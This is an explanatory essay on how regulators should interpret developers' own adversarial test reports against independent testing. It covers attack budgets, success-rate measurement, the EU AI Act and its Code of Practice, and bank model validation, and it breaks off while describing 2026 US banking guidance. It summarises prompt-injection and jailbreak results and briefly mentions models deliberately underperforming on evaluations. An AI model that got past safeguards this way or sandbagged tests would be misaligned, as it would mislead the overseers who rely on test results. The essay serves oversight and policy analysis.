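# How Regulators Should Weigh Developers' Own Adversarial Test Reports Against Independent Testing

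## What adversarial test reports contain and why regulators rely on them

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Many practitioners call it red teaming, after military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. A tester might try to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot, run a bank's risk model through a simulated market crash, or try to take over an insulin pump through its wireless link. Companies do this partly because a weakness that staff find before launch costs less than one that a criminal finds afterwards. In regulated industries, they also send the results to a regulator, which uses them to help decide whether a product may go on sale or stay in use.

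Much of what reaches that authority comes from developer-run tests, meaning tests that the product's developer designed, carried out or controlled. If such a test finds a failure, the report is fairly easy to use because it shows that the product failed and how. A clean report, which finds no failure or none above the accepted limit, is harder to interpret because either a strong product or a weak test can produce one.

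### "0 successes in 1,000 attempts"

Suppose an insurer wants to use an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their policies and drafts replies. The assistant's developer reports "0 successes in 1,000 attempts" to the regulator. Each attempt was an email with hidden instructions to reveal another customer's records, a type of attack called prompt injection. Before reporting that result, the developer had to make at least seven choices: which attacks to use, how many attempts to make, what skill and access to give the attackers, which version of the product to attack, what to count as success, when to stop, and which runs to report.

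The results of an adversarial test depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. If a developer tests a model with 1,000 emails that all hide their instructions in the same simple code, the result covers that trick and little else. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), testers ran four families of automated attack on two models from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, in which software keeps revising its approach from one attempt to the next. A developer who had tried only the fixed disguises could have submitted an accurate and nearly clean report on the same two models.

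The number 1,000 is ambiguous too. The testers may have tried to get 1,000 customers' files once each, ten files 100 times each, or one file 1,000 times. A target is one specific thing the attacker wants, such as one customer's file or an answer to one forbidden question. The attack success rate is the share of targets on which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds, so the developer's zero could mean zero targets out of 1,000, out of ten or out of one.

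An attacker who gets more tries is more likely to succeed at least once. If each try on a target succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published comparison of two methods of jailbreaking, or getting a model past its safeguards. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%, but the first got 392 outputs per harmful request and needed only one to work, while the second got a single output. At 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests, without any disguise, to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. With 50 tries each and the randomness of the output turned up, 83% of the requests got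 through.

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts it is based on, and developers often leave that out. VentureBeat compared the 2026 safety documents of four AI developers and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of prompt injection rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI's gave a single score.

The number of attempts is one part of the attack budget, which also includes the time, money, computing power, skill and access a test allows the attacker. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the budget in conversational turns, tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), retries, elapsed time and cost. Skill and access are harder to quantify. The 1,000 emails could have come from an intern with a list of known tricks, or from a specialist who had read the assistant's confidential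 instructions and written software to repeat whatever partly worked. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to make clear whether a test represents a typical user, an expert or someone malicious. OpenAI's playbook similarly says that a test of simple prompting supports claims only about simple prompting. It adds that too generous a budget can overstate a danger. That point is fair, since few criminals can spend as much as a national laboratory, though a company under test has an interest in making it.

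Results also depend on the product in which a model is tested. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic published both results. If it had published only the coding result, a regulator would have had no reason to suspect that attacks succeeded in the other setting.

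Someone has to decide whether each attack in an adversarial test succeeded, and some cases are unclear. For example, an insurer's assistant might refuse to hand over a file but confirm that a certain person is a customer. When there are thousands of outputs, the judge is usually another AI model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge's mistakes are skewed differently for each system, the measured failure rates are, on average, 46% for one and 60% for the other.

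The definition can also be deliberately narrow. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that outside hackers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays for reported flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one attack pattern that gets past the safeguards across many requests, so a trick that works on a single request does not count. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after the launch and that Anthropic replied it was not a real one. A regulator can't settle such a dispute without a definition that both sides accepted beforehand. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has since said it will work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on industry standards that include a common score for the severity of jailbreaks.

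One of the seven choices is when to stop. A test that ends because the launch date has arrived differs from one that ends because skilled testers ran out of ideas. A long run of failed attacks lowers the plausible success rate but never brings it to zero. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge, much like the invented example, in which people tried six thousand times to extract a secret from an email assistant built on Opus 4.6 and failed each time. Willison was impressed but still would not deploy such a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

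Finally, the developer chooses which runs to report. Selective reporting means running several tests and showing the regulator only the favourable ones, and it can happen without bad faith. For example, a developer might run the test three times, fix the holes exposed in the first two rounds and report only the third. Finding and fixing holes is the purpose of adversarial testing, but the regulator would still read the result differently if it knew that the developer had spent a month patching against the same 1,000 emails.

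Good records help regulators interpret a test that changed along the way. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who adjust a test between runs to document what they changed, why, and how it altered the results. The guidance, which comes from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, covers automated tests of ability and excludes red teaming, but the advice is easy to apply there too. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) go further in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They want evaluators to record a plan before testing begins, justify later changes, and report planned and exploratory tests separately. Evaluators need to record these details at the time because a regulator can rarely reconstruct them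 later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own paper because other researchers' logs lacked the detail they needed.

### Who does the testing, and who controls it

Whoever runs the test makes all seven choices, so it matters who that is. The developer's own staff usually test first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI companies, describes internal teams assessing a model's dangerous abilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders confirming or supplementing the work where appropriate.

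Those outsiders are often firms that the developer hires. OpenAI, for example, describes its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models, and whatever the tester discovers by using them, as confidential.

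A regulator can also accredit testers or assign them. With accreditation, the developer may still choose a tester from the approved list. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give a top rating. With assignment, the regulator chooses the tester. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a power that falls between the two. It can order a "skilled person" review of a firm, and either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm pays in both cases.

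The other two kinds of testing are done by the regulator's own staff and by outsiders who did not ask permission. The table shows the usual arrangement for each type of tester, though laws and contracts vary.

| Tester | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
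| Firm the developer hires | Developer | Developer | Developer, by negotiation | Developer | The firm, if the developer approves |
| Accredited body | Developer, from a list | Usually the developer | Law or a technical standard, plus the contract | Developer, within legal duties | Depends on the law |
| Assigned body | Regulator | Often the developer, through a fee or an order | Regulator | Developer, under a legal duty | Usually the regulator |
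| Regulator | Regulator | Taxpayers or industry fees | Regulator | Developer, under a duty or by agreement | Regulator, within secrecy rules |
| Uninvited outsider | Nobody | The outsider or a donor | The outsider | Developer, who can close the account | The outsider, at some legal risk |

Fully independent testing is done by a party that does not depend on the developer for money or management and controls its own conclusions. As the columns show, a tester can be independent in one respect but not in another. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it requires auditors to be financially independent of the companies but names no authority to approve them, so developers will presumably choose their own auditors.

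*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the resources needed to run it, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. In a 2025 joint exercise of government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. No record shows that Kenya ran a model. Its researchers helped decide what to test, but that does not establish that they could have repeated the test alone.

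The sharpest arguments are about publication. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that a company that opens with a right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". His objection seems too strong as a general rule, since some findings would show readers how to carry out an attack. The proposal's weakness is that the company decides which findings those are. Developers can also exert control in less visible ways than redaction. *Embedded Assessments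 for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records can undermine the credibility of the whole assessment.

Independent testers also don't necessarily have a larger attack budget. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and its sister model before Fable 5 went on sale, and Quartz (2026) reports that none found a universal jailbreak. Within a week of the launch, the US government had restricted the export of both models over a jailbreak, reportedly the work of Amazon researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

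### Why regulators use developers' reports anyway

Developers know their products best. They know which parts were hard to build, which fixes were hasty and where last year's version broke, and they can inspect the system in ways outsiders can't without their help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for much more outside scrutiny but concedes that a company's statements may draw on deep inside access yet lack credibility, while outsiders without conflicts of interest often can't see enough to judge the risk.

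Most outsiders also lack the resources to run some tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model as a malicious user might, to find out how dangerous it could become. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise to do the same, so it asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat the work. Their comments changed the final procedure. Developers can also rerun a test overnight after each update, which matters because, as Brundage and colleagues note, changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A regulator that insisted on doing all the testing itself would need staff it mostly lacks, at public expense, and would often finish testing a version after people had stopped using it.

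However, the developer gains from a clean result. Fraud is a smaller concern than the pressure Brundage and colleagues describe inside companies, where safety teams are pushed to narrow a test or sign off early so that a product ships on time. That pressure can affect each of the seven choices without anyone lying. A team might use slightly easier attacks, define a successful attack slightly more strictly, or stop on Friday instead of the following Wednesday. A hired firm faces a milder form of the same pressure because, as Kalkar and colleagues argue, a tester that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Several of these critics work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing and would gain from a bigger role for outsiders, so their remedies deserve some caution, but their description of the incentives is hard to dispute.

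### Why compare AI with banks and medical devices

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has little experience of how developers behave under it. Bank supervisors and medical device regulators have spent decades reading test results from the firms they oversee, and the two fields divide the work of checking differently. Banks have people other than a model's builders check it, which is called model validation. In Europe, makers of riskier medical devices must go through a notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates to check products and that the manufacturer usually pays. The AI Act also uses notified bodies for some AI systems, so the device sector's record is directly relevant. Both older fields also have a history of products that passed their tests and then failed in use, which AI regulators mostly lack.

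The comparison is limited because an attacker might study the test report to find what the tests missed, whereas a pacemaker battery fails through ordinary wear.

In banking, "developer" usually means the bank itself, which builds a model to measure its own risks and uses it in-house. A vendor model is one the bank bought from another company, and the bank may have to answer to its supervisor for a system whose inner workings the seller will not disclose.

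## Who tests AI under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two sets of rules on testing. One covers high-risk systems, meaning AI products for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or recognising faces, and AI with a safety function in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The other covers systemic-risk models, the most capable general-purpose models, which many companies build into their own products. Under both sets of rules, the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", does most of the testing. The rules differ in who may check that work and how closely.

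Neither set of rules fully covers some products. The high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover the insurer's email assistant, because the Act lists AI that prices life and health insurance but not AI that answers customers' emails. The model inside the assistant might count as a systemic-risk model, but tests of it would focus on dangers such as help with biological weapons, and few would check for leaked customer files.

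### High-risk systems: the developer usually checks its own work

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, the type of assessment depends on how the system will be used. For seven of the eight sensitive areas the Act lists, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control, the developer follows a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body.

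The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the three steps. The developer verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for building and testing products, meets the Act's rules. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Then it verifies that it designed and built the system as documented. A company that tested its hiring software with ten easy attacks alone would decide whether those were enough, at least until an authority asked to see the file. The Commission can later bring notified bodies into these seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

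The eighth area is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and software that claims to read emotions. Their developers can choose between internal control and a notified body if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, or the Commission's substitute specifications. They must use a notified body if neither exists yet or if they have applied only part of a standard. The developer picks the notified body, unless the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities or the EU's own institutions, in which case a public market surveillance authority does the checking.

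AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for the product's sector. Software that reads X-rays, for example, goes through the medical device procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. The EU revised this rule in July 2026, in a package of amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments make clear that a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI needs an outside assessor only if the law for its sector already requires one. If that law allows self-assessment only to manufacturers that apply the sector's standards, the manufacturer must also have applied standards that cover all the AI requirements.

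The system must meet the same requirement on attacks whichever route is used. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's edition, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The detailed wording, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning (tampering with training data), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) and attacks on confidential information.

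Those requirements apply to the product and don't specify how hard anyone must attack it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change for adversarial reasons or for non-adversarial ones, such as ordinary shifts in its input data. A face-recognition system might work well in poor lighting but fail when someone wears glasses printed with a pattern designed to fool it. A developer that tested only the effects of lighting would have a valid robustness result but no evidence of how the system handles attacks.

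The 2026 amendments also added a rule for high-risk systems that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. If such a system meets certain conditions in that law, the AI Act treats it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

The developer must record its tests in a technical file. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's edition, lists the file's contents, including the testing procedures, the test data, the metrics used for robustness, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Requiring all reports helps guard against selective reporting. A developer that ran three rounds of attacks and filed only the third report would have an incomplete file. If it filed all three, the dates could show an inspector that the clean result came after two bad ones.

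However, the annex has no entry for the number of attempts on each target, the attackers' skill or the access they had. A developer could probably leave these details out of the logs without clearly breaking the rule, though a careful one would include them. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form that notified bodies must accept.

### What a notified body can demand

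When a notified body takes part, it starts from the developer's file. *Annex VII*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the developer to apply to a notified body of its choice and declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. This stops a developer from running several applications at once and keeping the most favorable result, though it can still pick a body with a reputation for leniency.

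The notified body examines the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the developer's training and testing data. It may demand more evidence or further tests from the developer. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can get access to the trained model and its parameters (the numbers set during training) only if this is necessary and every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient. It must also give reasons for the request, and trade secret law still applies.

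This order protects the developer's secrets but somewhat weakens the attack. Many of the strongest attacks on image-recognition models start from the parameters, because a tester who has them can calculate which small change to a picture will alter the answer. A notified body that must first exhaust its other options will usually have to attack without the parameters, as a customer could.

A notified body also has no duty to run its own tests unless it is dissatisfied with the developer's. If a weak test produced a clean report, the details that would best help the notified body see the weakness are those Annex IV leaves to the developer's discretion. A sceptical notified body could ask for them, since it may demand further evidence, but it is hard to predict how many will be sceptical.

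The notified body's powers continue after it issues a certificate. The developer must tell it about changes that could affect compliance, and must let it into the premises where design and testing take place. The notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again.

The rules on conflicts of interest are strict except on fees. *Article 31*, in the European Commission's edition, requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Their managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI, and the ban on conflicting activities expressly covers consultancy. This rules out the familiar arrangement in which a firm advises a client on how to pass an assessment and then conducts it. But the article does not prevent the developer from paying for the assessment.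 Medical device makers, including the French company whose breast implants were found to contain industrial silicone, have long paid their notified bodies in the same way.

The 2026 amendments stop developers from choosing their own outside assessor in a few cases. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most powerful models, now also supervises many AI systems whose developer built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job immediately if it performs badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but can't shop around as banks did for credit ratings before 2008. The rule will rarely apply, because most listed uses need only internal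 control and AI in regulated products is largely outside this part of the AI Office's remit. That leaves mainly biometric systems.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the amendments, the duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. There is therefore no record yet of how notified bodies will treat a developer's attack tests under the Act.

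### Systemic-risk models and the Code of Practice

The rules for systemic-risk models already apply. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* (in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act) has required developers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

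The details are in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 after a nine-month drafting process led by independent experts. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show this some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risks, with a statement by the experts who chaired the work. They drafted this part assuming it would cover only about five to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

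Signatories must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. By default, both the developer's staff and outside evaluators test the model for each risk.

The Code defines "independent external" evaluators as people or organisations with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. They must also reach their conclusions free from its control, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The Code's requirement for financial independence is stricter than the rules for notified bodies. A testing firm that earns 2% of its income from one AI company is less dependent on it than a firm that earns 60%, but the definition gives no figure at which dependence begins.

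A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The reference model must have gone on sale before the Code appeared, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to occur, and it must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks of its abilities. There must also be no known difference in abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

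The exemption makes sense for a minor update, since a month of outside testing would reveal little about a model that barely differs from the last one. Its weak point is the word "known". A model can score the same as its predecessor on capability benchmarks while its safeguards have become easier to break, and the surest way to discover that is to attack the new model. The developer's staff still have to test the safeguards, but under the exemption they may be the only people who do. Small differences may also add up over successive models, because a model that has gone through the full assessment can serve as the reference for the next one.

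In the second situation, a developer looks early for qualified outside evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but cannot appoint any. It may then go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer sets the terms of the offer, so if the pay is low and the confidentiality clause harsh, it could truthfully report that nobody suitable came forward. The AI Office does receive a written justification, and it could ask to see the terms.

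Appendix 3.4 of the Code describes what both internal and external evaluators need. They should have adequate access to the model, which may mean access to its internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards, so that they can measure what it could do without them. They should also get information such as the model's standing instructions and earlier test results, and enough computing power to repeat long tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. It also lists indicative qualifications for evaluators, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field.

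The reporting duties are more demanding than Annex IV's. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a report containing all results relevant to the risks, how it ran and scored each test, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. The report must also describe the access and resources that internal and external testers received, which covers much of the attack budget. The signatory must attach any available reports from the external testers, within existing confidentiality obligations, and explain why it chose those testers. It must also keep a detailed description of the tests for at least ten years, which the AI Office can request.

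The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is too few to reliably catch scoring mistakes. If the developer's automated judge wrongly marked 2% of the outputs in a large test as safe, five random samples would have a 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, chance of including at least one of those errors. For a 90% chance, the AI Office would need about 114 samples. The Code lets it ask for a "sufficiently large number", so it can easily fix this problem if it requests more samples and its staff have time to read them.

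The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before launch. If it considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days late. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Testing by outsiders continues after launch. Unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train their models on these evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to patch a model against one set of attacks. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, which addresses two of the main risks to outsiders, account closures and legal threats. Signatories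 normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But the developer still selects the evaluators, using its own published criteria.

### "Internal or independent external testing"

Industry has objected that the Code demands more than the Act does. The objection rests on *Recital 114* (European Commission edition), one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's purpose. It describes adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Industry reads this as giving developers a choice, so a company that tests its model thoroughly with its own staff has done what the law requires. On this reading, the Code takes that choice away by making outside evaluators the default.

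Defenders of the Code can reply that it binds only the companies that sign it. The recital also contains the words "as appropriate", so the choice between internal and external testing may depend on the model and the risk rather than on the developer's preference. The AI Office has taken a similar position in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, where it describes outside evaluators as a key element of the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

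Industry's argument seems right about the Act but weaker about the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code doesn't break the law merely by testing with only its own staff. It would still have to persuade the AI Office that its testing was state of the art, which could be difficult if its main competitors all used outside evaluators. The Code's two exemptions also make the dispute less important, since a signatory that qualifies for either one can avoid using outside evaluators.

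### What the AI Office can do itself

The AI Office can also test models without relying on the developer's choice of evaluator. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, *Article 92* (European Commission edition) allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the board of national representatives. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing before requesting access to the model. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*.

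The Commission gave itself broad powers for these tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026). It can request access to the source code, the model's parameters and the computers that host the model. This may include, but isn't limited to, every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, and it can be ordered to switch off logging so that it can't monitor the evaluators. A notified body, by contrast, can get access to the parameters only after all other means of assessment have failed.

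The Commission can hire outside experts of its own choosing for this work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer, and whether the two had a contract during at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically exclude them. That is probably unavoidable at present, because many of the people who can test these models have worked for the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

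The AI Office needs enough skilled staff to use these powers. When the Code came out in 2025, its chairs wrote that the Office had hired excellent people but too few. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also recommended the faster hiring and higher pay that the UK's AI Security Institute had used to recruit from leading developers. They worried that staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier AI developments. The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leave the amount to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

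Since it can't test every model itself, the AI Office is also trying to improve the evaluators that developers hire. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and how independent such evaluators should be. Experts from 19 organisations attended in July and discussed a proposal to score evaluators on both points. The European Commission reports that they gave positive feedback but also raised some concerns and asked for clarifications, including on the proposed criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response in October and said its views might change as the field develops.

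A score would suit the problem with "dependence" because a firm that earns 2% of its income from a developer could score differently from one that earns 60%. The AI Office would also have a reason to question a developer that kept hiring low-scoring evaluators. The scheme covers evaluators whom developers engage under the Code, but not the experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. Developers would still choose their evaluators and could pick the most agreeable firm among those with good scores.

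### Who sets the attack budget

Even an independent tester may have few resources for attacking the system. For each route, the table shows who decides how much effort goes into the attack.

| Route | Who tests | Who picks the outside tester | Who sets the attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control, for most listed uses | Developer | No outside tester | Developer |
| Notified body, for some biometric systems | Developer, then the notified body if it is dissatisfied | Usually the developer | Developer at first; the notified body for tests it orders or runs |
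| Regulated products | Developer, with a notified body if the sector's law requires one | Usually the developer | Developer at first; the notified body for tests it orders or runs |
| Systemic-risk model under the Code | Developer and, by default, outside evaluators | Developer | Developer, subject to the Code's minimum standards |
| AI Office evaluation | AI Office or its appointed experts | Commission | Commission |

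For high-risk systems, *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Setting the threshold in advance prevents a developer from seeing a 4% failure rate and then declaring 5% the limit. But the developer chooses the threshold, and the provision doesn't specify how many attacks to run or how strong they must be. Without those details, a limit such as "no more than 1% of targets" means little.

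The Code comes closer to setting a rule on how hard evaluators must try. Under Appendix 3.2, their methods for drawing out a model's abilities must be at least as good as those of people who might misuse it. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms during the test, and give it the tools it is likely to have in use. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to check their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking and hostile retraining.

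So the minimum budget depends on the attacker in the scenario, and the developer writes that scenario. A few weeks of ordinary jailbreaking might match the abilities of a lone amateur planning a biological attack, but would fall far short of those of a well-funded group with its own machine-learning engineers. The AI Office can challenge a scenario that looks too mild. This may be a better use of its time than checking individual test results, because a mild scenario lowers the standard for every test based on it.

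The Code's security goal is meant to stop people from breaking in and stealing a model. It lists the opponents against whom a developer must protect its models and computers. The glossary describes one of them as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. This attacker already has major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The rules on testing a model's behaviour don't mention the EUR 1 million figure, and no developer has to spend that much trying to jailbreak its own product.

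Ten people working for four months put in 40 person-months. A team of four working for the Code's suggested 20 business days puts in about four person-months. A regulator who assumed that a clean report took the larger effort would overestimate the human effort about tenfold and think the report much stronger than it is.

Outside evaluators under the Code can argue for more time or deeper access, and they can record in their reports what they did not get, but the developer decides what to offer. The Commission can set the amount of time and access without the developer's agreement, but only in an evaluation under Article 92, and it needs staff or hired experts who can use that time and access well.

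## How bank supervisors check models and order attack exercises

Bank supervisors also leave most testing to the firm that built the product, but they have thought for longer about who inside the firm should do it. Large banks use models to decide who gets a loan, price trades and estimate how much they could lose. The loss estimates help set how much capital a bank must have, meaning funding from shareholders that can absorb losses. Lower estimates let the bank lend more or pay out more with the same capital, so it has a reason to build lenient models. Evidence including JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses and studies of banks' reported risk suggests that banks are tempted to do so.

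### Effective challenge inside the bank

For 15 years, the main American text on the subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed.

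Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus rises with every model approved, lacks competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the trading desk can ignore their objections. The guidance therefore said that validators should generally not build or use the model, or have a stake in whether it was found valid. It suggested tying their pay to the quality of their reviews. It also treated a pattern of cases in which the bank changed a model because of validation as a sign of influence. A supervisor could similarly ask an AI developer whether its internal red team's findings have led it to change its models.

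Validation had three parts. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator checks whether the design makes sense and whether the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, and try extreme values to find where the model breaks down.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares predictions with events. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, someone has to find out why.
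- **Ongoing monitoring.** After launch, the bank watches for changes in its customers, products or markets. It also tracks how often staff override the model, because frequent overrides suggest that it needs work.

Testing a model with extreme inputs comes closest to adversarial testing, although the validator is looking for the model's limits rather than imitating an opponent trying to deceive it.

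Under SR 11-7, a developer's test results were evidence for the validator to examine. The developer was an important source of information but could not be "an objective or sole source" for judging the model. Developers could do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent person critically reviewed that work and did further checks. The bank also had to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it might fail.

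This arrangement gives validators much better access than most outsiders get. They can usually read the code, question the builders and ask about versions that failed. But validators and builders have the same employer, and both may suffer if a model that the business wants is late. SR 11-7 dealt with this partly by asking internal auditors, who also work for the bank, to check whether validators had the right incentives to find and report problems.

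### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

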